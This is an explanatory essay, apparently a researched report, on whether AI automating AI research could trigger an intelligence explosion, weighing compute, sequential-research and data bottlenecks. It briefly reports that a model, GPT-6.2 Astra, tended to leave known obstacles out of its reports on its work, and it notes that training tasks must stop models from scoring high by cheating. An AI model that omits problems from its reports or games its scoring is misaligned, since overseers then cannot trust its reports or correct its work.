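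Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, 1 per cent in March and 26 per cent in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3. None had reached AL5, where AI would identify a problem and devise, develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

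The 26 per cent figure is a poor guide to speed on its own. If it meant 26 per cent of the original working time, and AI did that part instantly while everything else went at the old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also helped people do the other 74 per cent twice as fast, research would go 2.7 times as fast. The shared work therefore matters more to the total than the work that Claude leads. Even these estimates may be too high, because Anthropic built the index from current work records, such as Slack messages, which may include tasks that nobody would have bothered with before AI made them easy.

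OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that fits this description still needs people to choose the research questions.

OpenAI's agents also need human help during tasks. OpenAI estimated how long a person would take to do each task that researchers had given to agents. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months, over half involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. The figure averages over six months in which the models improved, so the latest agents may need less help than it suggests.

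In November 2026, OpenAI rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model that the company had released to outside users with that rating. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of the five tests it used:

- finding the cause of failed OpenAI experiments from their code and logs
- writing a kernel that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than an existing one and gives the same output
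- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving an already trained model at a given task within a fixed budget of time and compute
- building a model from competition data and comparing its predictions with reference solutions

All five tests supply the problem, and none measures whether the model can judge if a problem is worth solving. This is consistent with how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defined High in April 2025: an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. If OpenAI still used that definition in November, a High rating means that the model provides excellent engineering help, but not that it could have avoided the mistakes made by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

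Mowshowitz cites a very large jump in the score for training a small language model as a sign of how suddenly AI can go from slightly to very helpful at a task. He doubts that the five tests alone give a good picture, but thinks they are enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model internally. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That makes supervision harder, because a researcher who relies on an agent's summary may not learn that the experiment went wrong.

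### More code per engineer

Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day into the company's software as before AI. But code is only one input to research. If each one per cent increase in code raises research output by a third of a per cent, with everything else unchanged, then eight times the code would double the output, because the cube root of eight is two. Thomas Kwa similarly argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

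People also have to check the code that AI writes. At Anthropic, human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Automatic tests can't yet replace the reviewers. METR asked maintainers of software projects to judge changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard coding benchmark's tests, and found that they would reject roughly half. AI may take over more of the reviewing, but until people trust its judgments, extra code can just add to what they have to review.

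A company must then combine its researchers' work. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step, from designing an improvement to fitting it into a core training run, can hold up the whole process. If every researcher produces twice as many promising changes, colleagues have twice as many to test and fit together. OpenAI gives no figure for how much time this coordination takes, but the falling attendance at its office hours suggests that AI has reduced one part of it, the time researchers spend asking other teams for technical help.

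Researchers' estimates of their own productivity are hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold, gentic.news reports. The respondents couldn't observe how long the same work would have taken without the model. They may also have counted extra code and experiments that did nothing for the next model. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark gains is a closer measure of the company's progress, and it is less than half as large.

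Benjamin Todd thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

The number of experiments is a better sign of research activity than the amount of code. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company links the rise to wider use of coding agents, but its compute had also grown a great deal since 2025, and that alone would have allowed more experiments.

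## Running experiments and training on a fixed stock of chips

Even an AI system with excellent judgement would have to test its ideas, because theory is a poor guide to which changes will improve a neural network. A change that makes sense on paper may slow learning, or it may help on its own but do nothing when combined with other changes. So developers train one network with the change and another without it, and compare the two. Experimental compute is the computing power used to try out ideas, rather than for the final training run that produces a finished model.

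### What experiments cost

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10 per cent of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, basic research, AI-generated training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

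Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu used the figures to check whether OpenAI was unusual. Final training runs took about 23 per cent of the research budget at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, although OpenAI was spending more than twenty times as much as either company.

The OpenAI figure is rough. It comes from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over, and how many chips it used to train GPT-4.5 (between 40,000 and 100,000). Even if the final training runs had cost twice as much as Epoch AI thinks, four-fifths of the money would still have gone elsewhere.

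Spending overstates how much computation the experiments use. Chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs fail, and while researchers debug, whereas developers keep them busy during a final training run. AI agents that work through the night could use some of that idle time, but this would be a one-time gain. If chips are idle for half of the paid-for time, filling all of it would double the number of experiments and leave no idle time.

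### More researchers on the same chips

If AI multiplies research labour while the number of chips stays the same, how much more research gets done depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

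The standard formula, with equal weights, is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, and all three start at 1. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, the rule Cotra used to estimate how much faster researchers must already be working. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so raising labour a hundredfold with compute fixed gives R = 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2.

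| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 270 | none |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers are added. The value of σ also affects how large r must be for acceleration to sustain itself. If better algorithms add AI researchers but no experiments, r must exceed 2 at the start, because a one per cent rise in labour adds only half a per cent to effort. At σ = 1, the threshold stays at 2 as labour grows. After a hundredfold rise in labour, it is 1.1 at σ = 2 and about 100 at σ = 0.5, which is far above any estimate of r for software.

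The table also leaves out the chips that AI researchers need to run on. Suppose a developer gets its hundredfold rise in labour by running AI researchers on half of its experimental compute. Effort still rises 29-fold at σ = 2 and sevenfold at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5 it doesn't rise at all, because the lost experiments cancel the whole gain. Developers already face this choice. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used by coding models in internal use had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't disclose the share itself, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably still low.

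Economists have estimated this elasticity for labour and capital in other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives a range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87. If those values applied to AI research, unlimited labour could speed up algorithmic progress by between 2 and 100 times. Epoch researchers had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which Davidson calculates would cap the speed-up at about 6 times.

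He doubts that the range would hold in an intelligence explosion, which would multiply the ratio of labour to capital by thousands or more. The studies often cover industries in which that ratio varied by a factor of about two. They also compare larger and smaller numbers of workers, so they don't measure the effect of workers thinking faster or becoming more intelligent. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input, which AI researchers might do in days.

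### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how strongly that ratio moved with the relative price.

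They analysed the data in two ways. The first assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research however large the company's best models are. Under this assumption, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When wages rose by one per cent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent.

The other counts how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model a company can afford. Frontier models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers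 add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

How much a fixed stock of chips slows AI research depends on whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models. If tests of a fixed size stay informative, better algorithms let the same chips run more and more of them, and AI labour can make up for much of the shortage of chips. If a test has to be, say, a hundredth of the size of the largest run, the same chips allow the same number of tests however good the algorithms become. Whitfill and Wu show that an intelligence explosion on fixed chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

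The version without frontier experiments has better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The same training figure also appears on both sides of their equation, which helps explain why the equation seems to fit the data so closely.

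Epoch AI's breakdown suggests a worse ratio of other work to final training runs. If final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development budget, other work used about nine times as much compute as the final runs, rather than a third as much. Presumably most of what OpenAI recorded as training was experimentation.

The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that compute and labour are complements. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to fill in many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

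Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and experimental compute and see how much each team achieves. That would be expensive, though varying the amount of AI labour instead of moving people would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

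### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments can mislead because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for pretraining compound over five years to an eightfold gain for small models and almost a hundredfold gain at the frontier. A developer who ran only small experiments would have missed most of the gain at the frontier.

The notes to Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) name two breakthroughs of this kind. One is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which lets each part of a text draw directly on every other part. The other is mixture of experts, which divides a network into many sections and uses only a few of them for each piece of input. If such methods help only in large models, AI researchers who run only small experiments could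 easily discard the next one.

Running every experiment at full size would allow too few experiments. The money in OpenAI's 2024 budget that didn't go on final training runs would have paid for about nine more sets of those runs, or about 9,000 tests at a thousandth of the size.

A better option is to test a method at several small sizes and follow the trend. Suppose a new method is 0.8 times as efficient as the old one at a small size, equally efficient at ten times that size, and 1.25 times as efficient at a hundred times that size. A researcher who tried only the smallest size would reject it. But if the trend continued, the new method would be about 2.4 times as efficient as the old one at 100,000 times the smallest size. This approach misses methods whose advantage appears only at sizes larger than those tested.

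The alternative is to look for methods that suit small runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories already do this to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson has three main replies to the objection that a fixed stock of chips will hold AI researchers back: they can run smaller experiments, choose experiments better, and use more efficient models.

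The case for smaller experiments rests partly on GPT-4. Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI accurately predicted some of that model's properties from runs with less than a thousandth of its training compute. This is evidence for the case, but OpenAI was predicting how a design would perform as it grew. Choosing between untested designs is harder, and a small test would mislead about a design that suits only large models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to learn from tests a thousandth of the size gives a company a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this doesn't affect whether progress feeds on itself unless AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from ever smaller tests.

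AI researchers could get more from the same chips by choosing experiments better, finding bugs before a run starts, watching every run and stopping the hopeless ones early, and examining each result in more depth than people have time for. But if one experiment in twenty currently teaches the developer something useful, perfect selection can make the chips at most twenty times as productive. After that, progress will again depend on how many experiments the chips can run. If ideas keep getting harder to find, each new one will need more experiments than the last, and progress on fixed chips will slow. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also showed that AI does not yet select experiments well.

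Davidson's strongest reply is that models become more efficient. When algorithms become twice as efficient, testing a model at any given level of ability takes half the compute. The same chips can then support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution, and the threshold for r goes back to 1.

The reply fails if only experiments near the frontier are useful. A more efficient algorithm also makes the frontier model more capable, so a near-frontier test that used one per cent of the company's compute still uses one per cent. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but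 GPT-6 probably won't* notes that OpenAI historically increased its training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, with GPT-5 as the exception. If progress had depended on near-frontier experiments, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

That is a good argument against an elasticity close to zero. It is weaker against one of about 0.8, because research staff and smaller experiments multiplied over the same years and could have partly offset the loss. It also casts further doubt on Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate, which assumes the number of these experiments stayed the same.

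Davidson adds that AI has many routes to improvement and needs only one that uses little compute. For example, better scaffolds or training material that AI systems produce for one another might improve AI a lot. Ord, though, expects the quick routes to run out soon.

Davidson guesses that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1, based on how much faster he thinks algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today with no extra chips. He finds a speedup of less than tenfold implausible and one of less than thirtyfold somewhat implausible, drawing on conversations with AI researchers and his own thinking about what so much labour could do. These are intuitions about a situation far outside anyone's experience. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were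 as good as its best one. The researchers' guesses suggest that quality matters a great deal, though the sample is small.

Within Davidson's range for the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, the compute bottleneck has only a modest effect at first. With a thousand times the labour, research effort rises tenfold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises 20-fold and about 320-fold respectively. Davidson therefore expects a compute shortage to slow an intelligence explosion only in its later stages, if at all. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute, which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency, could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

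The stock of chips isn't fixed in practice. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### How long a training run takes

After the experiments, the developer has to train the new model. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days, and Eth and Davidson describe pretraining for the most powerful models as several months of continuous work by large data centres. Training is slow partly because each adjustment to the network starts from the result of the previous one, so the developer can't make them all at once. Extra chips let each adjustment use more data, but beyond a certain point this helps less and less.

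Developers can also choose how long a training run lasts. On a fixed stock of chips, a run half as long uses half the compute and generally produces a weaker model, so it makes sense to wait for the better model when progress is slow. But if progress is very fast, a model that takes four months to train may be out of date before it is finished, and developers would have good reason to train for less time.

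Better algorithms can shorten training runs. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer uses part of the gain to cut training time from two months to about 20 days, and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent one, since run times could shrink towards zero as long as each run was somewhat shorter than the last.

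Training runs that get "somewhat shorter" each generation must shrink by a steady proportion, or their length may level off. If runs take 4 months, then 3.5, then 3.25, with each saving half the size of the one before, they never go below 3 months. Suppose instead that efficiency triples in each generation and the developer cuts every run by a third. The runs then last 4 months, 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and so on, and any number of them add up to less than a year. But effective training compute doubles in each generation instead of tripling. The researchers must also find each threefold gain in less time than the last, which may require experiments.

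### Research that has to happen in order

Some experiments can't start until others finish, because their design depends on the earlier results. Suppose a new design involves six decisions with ten options each, and the best option for each depends on the decisions before it. A researcher who makes the decisions in order needs 60 experiments, in six rounds of ten. Avoiding the wait between rounds would mean testing every combination, which takes a million experiments. If the chips can run ten week-long experiments at a time, the step-by-step search takes six weeks and the exhaustive search takes 100,000 weeks.

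Faster researchers can remove the gaps between rounds. If people need a week after every round to study the results and set up the next, the project takes twelve weeks. An AI system that does this work instantly cuts that to six. To shorten the project further, it must make the experiments themselves shorter or skip some rounds, for instance by predicting a result well enough that the test is unnecessary.

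The usual growth equation has no minimum time for an improvement. Even at λ = 0.5, about 480 million times the research effort would cut the time for an improvement from five months to ten minutes.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026) uses a robot factory to illustrate why adding workers can speed up research only so much. Suppose engineers at the factory want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes. They have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how far AI research can run in parallel as a critical and overlooked factor in whether a technological singularity happens.

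Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and more advanced robots might rebuild the factory far more quickly. Similarly, a reliable way to predict the outcome of a training run would replace many rounds of trial and error in AI research. Progress could accelerate despite the need to work in sequence, but only as fast as such tools improve. If millions of AI researchers suddenly arrived, they would still have to build those tools first, within the limits of the old ones.

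This makes running an AI researcher faster more valuable than running more copies of it. Even a thousand copies have to finish the fifth round of a project before starting the sixth, but one copy that thinks ten times as fast can shorten the wait between rounds.

### How short a generation can get

Suppose a generation consists of eight months of research followed by four months of training. If research becomes ten times as fast, it takes 0.8 months, and the whole generation takes 4.8 months instead of 12. The developer then completes two and a half generations in the time one used to take. Amdahl's law applies again here, because AI hasn't sped up training. Even if research took no time, each generation would still take four months.

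A tenfold gain in research speed is hard to achieve on fixed chips. Suppose speed rises in proportion to research effort, with compute and labour weighted equally. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, a tenfold gain takes a hundred times the labour. If it is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the speed, so research still takes at least four months and the generation at least eight.

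Developers can save time by researching the next model while the current one trains. They could then finish a new model every four months, even though each takes 4.8 months from start to finish. But research and training then compete for the same chips. The AI doing the research is also an older model than the one in training, so each improvement takes longer to benefit the research.

The other way to shorten a generation is to improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Developers can change its instructions, build a better scaffold around it, or train it a little further. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a few such improvements were equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, though only in particular fields. Experiments with these methods usually take little compute, so they ease the shortage of experimental compute as well as the delay from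 training new models.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and its relatives, show how much a developer can gain this way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach them to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI presumes that they started from GPT-4o and its smaller version, and assumes that the extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train those base models. An update that takes 10 per cent of the compute of a four-month run would need about twelve days on the same chips. It might take twice that in practice, since Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining. With research ten times as fast, the generation would then last about seven weeks.

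A developer may not be able to keep improving the same base model indefinitely by training it further. Pretraining has traditionally supplied most of a model's abilities, and later training has mostly refined them. Reinforcement learning now contributes more to those abilities than it used to, but its runs are getting longer as developers rely on it more.

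## Finding the data to train on

A developer with enough chips and good research ideas still needs something for the successor to learn from. There are four main kinds of training data:

- human text, such as books, web pages and public code, which supplies most of pretraining
- expert demonstrations, which record step by step how a skilled person does a task
- practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results
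- experience from real use, which comes from customers putting a finished model to work

Of the sources of training data, human text is the closest to running out. AI can already make much of its own practice material in mathematics and programming, but it depends on people for demonstrations of most other skills. Data from real use takes time to gather and often belongs to customers who don't want to share it.

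### How much human text is left

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes low-quality text and allows for training on good text more than once. They expected language models to be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

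Demand for training text is growing much faster than the supply. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year while the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Developers usually increase the size of the network and the amount of text in equal proportion, so four times the compute each year calls for twice the text. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. The shortage is worse in some areas, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists as high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English.

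But demand for text doubles every year only because compute keeps growing. On a fixed stock of chips, a training run can't process twice as much text every year. A shortage of text would therefore slow the progress leading up to a software-only explosion more than the explosion itself.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit drops quickly after that. With too many repetitions, a network overfits, which means it memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones.

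Kim and colleagues reduced this problem in experiments with only 200 million tokens. They used much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by keeping the network's numbers small. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. In further training on mathematics, similar methods did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard approach did with 73 billion.

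If demand doubles every year, a fivefold saving postpones a shortage by two to three years. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the 5.17 figure assumes unlimited compute and comes from experiments with less than a millionth of the available text. Using extra compute to save text makes sense for a company that is rapidly adding chips, but much less sense during a software-only explosion, when chips are the scarce input.

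### Tasks to practise on

A practice environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program. The model would make a table of revenue by region, and a grader would score the result by comparing it with a correct table. In another environment, the model would fix a bug in real code, and the grader would run the software's tests.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that build training environments for them. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. One interviewee put the price of a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Simpler website copies cost about $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models.

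In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training takes $2,400 of compute per task, so training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion. These sums are small next to the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026. According to the interviewees, the harder problem is making more tasks while maintaining quality, which includes preventing models from getting high scores by cheating.

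A task must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Reinforcement learning often works by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, 64 attempts have a 73 per cent chance of including at least one success. One interviewee would drop a task once the pass rate reached about 70 per cent. As a model improves, it therefore needs new, harder tasks. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* warns that the few hundred handwritten tasks in a typical benchmark are far too few to train on.

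AI can write the software for a training environment, but one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people use it to make many copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful for training. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the main constraint is human expertise. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design tasks that teach a model to resist attacks, and only a limited number are available to hire.

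### Keeping the answers that pass

Synthetic data is training material that AI makes. In mathematics and programming, a developer can produce it as follows.

1. The model writes many attempts at each problem.
2. A checker tests them, for instance by running the code or comparing the final answer with a known one.
3. The developer discards the attempts that fail and trains the model on the rest.
4. The improved model attempts harder problems, and the cycle repeats.

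A model can improve on itself in this way because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the checker picks out the correct attempt, and training on it makes the model more likely to use the same approach again.

Harder problems need a more reliable checker. The table assumes a checker that accepts every correct answer but also lets some wrong ones through.

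| Attempts that are correct | Kept answers that are correct, if 1% of wrong ones pass | If 20% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 5% | 84% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.5% |

So a checker that works well on today's problems may be useless on problems that the model almost never solves.

Mathematics and code suit this method because a computer can often check an answer in seconds, with few mistakes, and can do so millions of times. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. When quality is a matter of judgement, the developer needs a human or AI judge, and both make mistakes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees noted that even in programming, many solutions pass the tests but some are better designed than others.

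AI research falls somewhere in between. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress. This works for a faster kernel, but finding out whether a research question was worth asking may take months. Tom Davidson adds in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) that data on coding is plentiful, but much less data demonstrates good research judgement.

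### Training on unfiltered output

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output, a process known as model collapse. Errors build up and the output becomes less varied.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on model collapse used unfiltered model output, whereas developers usually filter theirs. It also reviews later studies, which found that errors stay within bounds if the developer keeps adding data from round to round, and that mixing in human data makes training more stable.

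Yi and colleagues tested filtering by training an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retraining it 40 times on its own pictures. The pictures degraded badly without a filter, but with one they ended up looking about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

The improvement has a limit. In Yi and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the retrained model's error has two parts. Doubling the number of synthetic examples halves the random part, but adding examples doesn't remove the other part, which depends partly on the checker's bias. Over many rounds, the model converges on the checker's judgment of what is correct, including its mistakes, so early gains level off or reverse unless the checker is unbiased. A stricter checker changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up.

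*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that AI-made data, once verified, can sometimes work better than the full human-written set. But a developer who relies on an AI judge to pick out good business plans for training will tend to get a model with the judge's blind spots.

### Learning from fewer examples

A learner with high sample efficiency needs few examples to reach a given level of skill. People are far more sample-efficient than AI. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice.

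A large gain in sample efficiency would remove much of the data problem. Suppose an AI needs a million recorded examples to learn a skill, and an expert can record ten a day. A hundred experts would need 1,000 days. If the AI became a thousand times as sample-efficient, it would need only a thousand examples, which the same experts could record in one day.

Davidson sees several ways to make AI learn more efficiently from data. Developers could find better training algorithms, or get models to learn more from material in their working memory, without retraining. AI could also turn a few real examples into a lot of practice material, or discover an entirely new approach to learning. People show that efficient learning is possible. But Davidson is unsure how much more sample-efficient language model training has become, and Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving is tiny compared with the gap between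 AI and people.

### Would a shortage of data stop an explosion?

Transformer reports the argument that the need for data will slow the step from coding to general ability. One of its main sources is Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI. Reed suspects that even if every employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera and explained their work, developers would first need months of recordings, their first attempt to use them would fail, and many such delays would add several years. Davidson thinks the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion but would be surprised if it more than doubled the time the explosion took.

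Davidson and Reed agree on more than this suggests. Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects AI to automate that research but denies that general superintelligence will quickly follow. They disagree mainly about what happens afterwards, particularly whether AI that improves itself inside a data centre can soon learn to do the rest of the world's work.

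Davidson argues that a software-only explosion doesn't need a growing quantity of data, because better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. That is reasonable about quantity, but he concedes that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text gives only a one-time boost, although AI may be able to automate making practice material. Estimates of r from past progress could therefore be too high for a period when developers have run out of better human data.

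Davidson expects progress to slow once AI surpasses the best human experts, because it will have to create better training examples than any that exist. He also expects a slowdown when AI invents a new technique, because it will have no equivalent of the millions of human posts and programs that taught it about the transformer. He thinks these problems make every step harder by roughly the same amount, so each step takes longer, but progress can still accelerate.

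The arithmetic supports him if the handicap is constant. Suppose successive steps would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the first step takes 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third about 3.4 times, all three take 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate. In the growth equation, a constant handicap lowers c, which affects only the speed, while a growing one lowers r. The handicap could grow because harder problems need more reliable checkers. It could also shrink, as Davidson expects, if AI gets better at learning from few examples.

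His case also assumes that learning methods transfer between fields, even though trained networks don't. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the program AlphaZero mastered both games with the same method. Developers invented the transformer for text and then found that it worked for images, sound and robots. These examples only partly support his case. AlphaZero's games had exact rules and scores, and a transformer trained on text still has to learn about images from images. A method can work in a new field and still need a lot of data there.

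Davidson suggests developing learning methods on some digital tasks, trying them on very different digital tasks and a few real jobs, and keeping those that transfer. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was better without a varied set of real problems. A company could include some real problems in its tests, but it would learn little about skills unlike those tested.

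Reed also argues that for most valuable tasks the data doesn't exist, so even a huge gain in sample efficiency would leave AI with nothing to learn from. Code is unusual because the text is the work. For most jobs, people have written descriptions and advice but haven't recorded the steps. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks simulations can't fill the gap because some facts, such as what customers will want, emerge only when people make real choices.

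Davidson answers that people could record their work. If a thousand people in each job filmed themselves and their screens for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. This is a good reply for work that repeats every day. But none of the recordings would show a project longer than four months from start to finish, so they would be little help with judging a ten-year investment. Human managers also lack that knowledge when they start, and they learn it on the job. An AI that learned as efficiently as they do could do the same, but only after it was given the job.

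Companies may refuse to hand over records that give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects them to accept deals that give them sole use of any AI trained on their data. He guesses AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software-only explosion. In November 2026, he still thought neither a data bottleneck nor AI that excels only in the lab would stop an explosion, according to Forethought's podcast notes.

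Davidson's argument is stronger for work that a computer can simulate and score, while Reed's is stronger for skills that depend on slow results or other people's reactions. AI could therefore improve explosively at the first kind of work but slowly at the second.

### An explosion in code and mathematics alone

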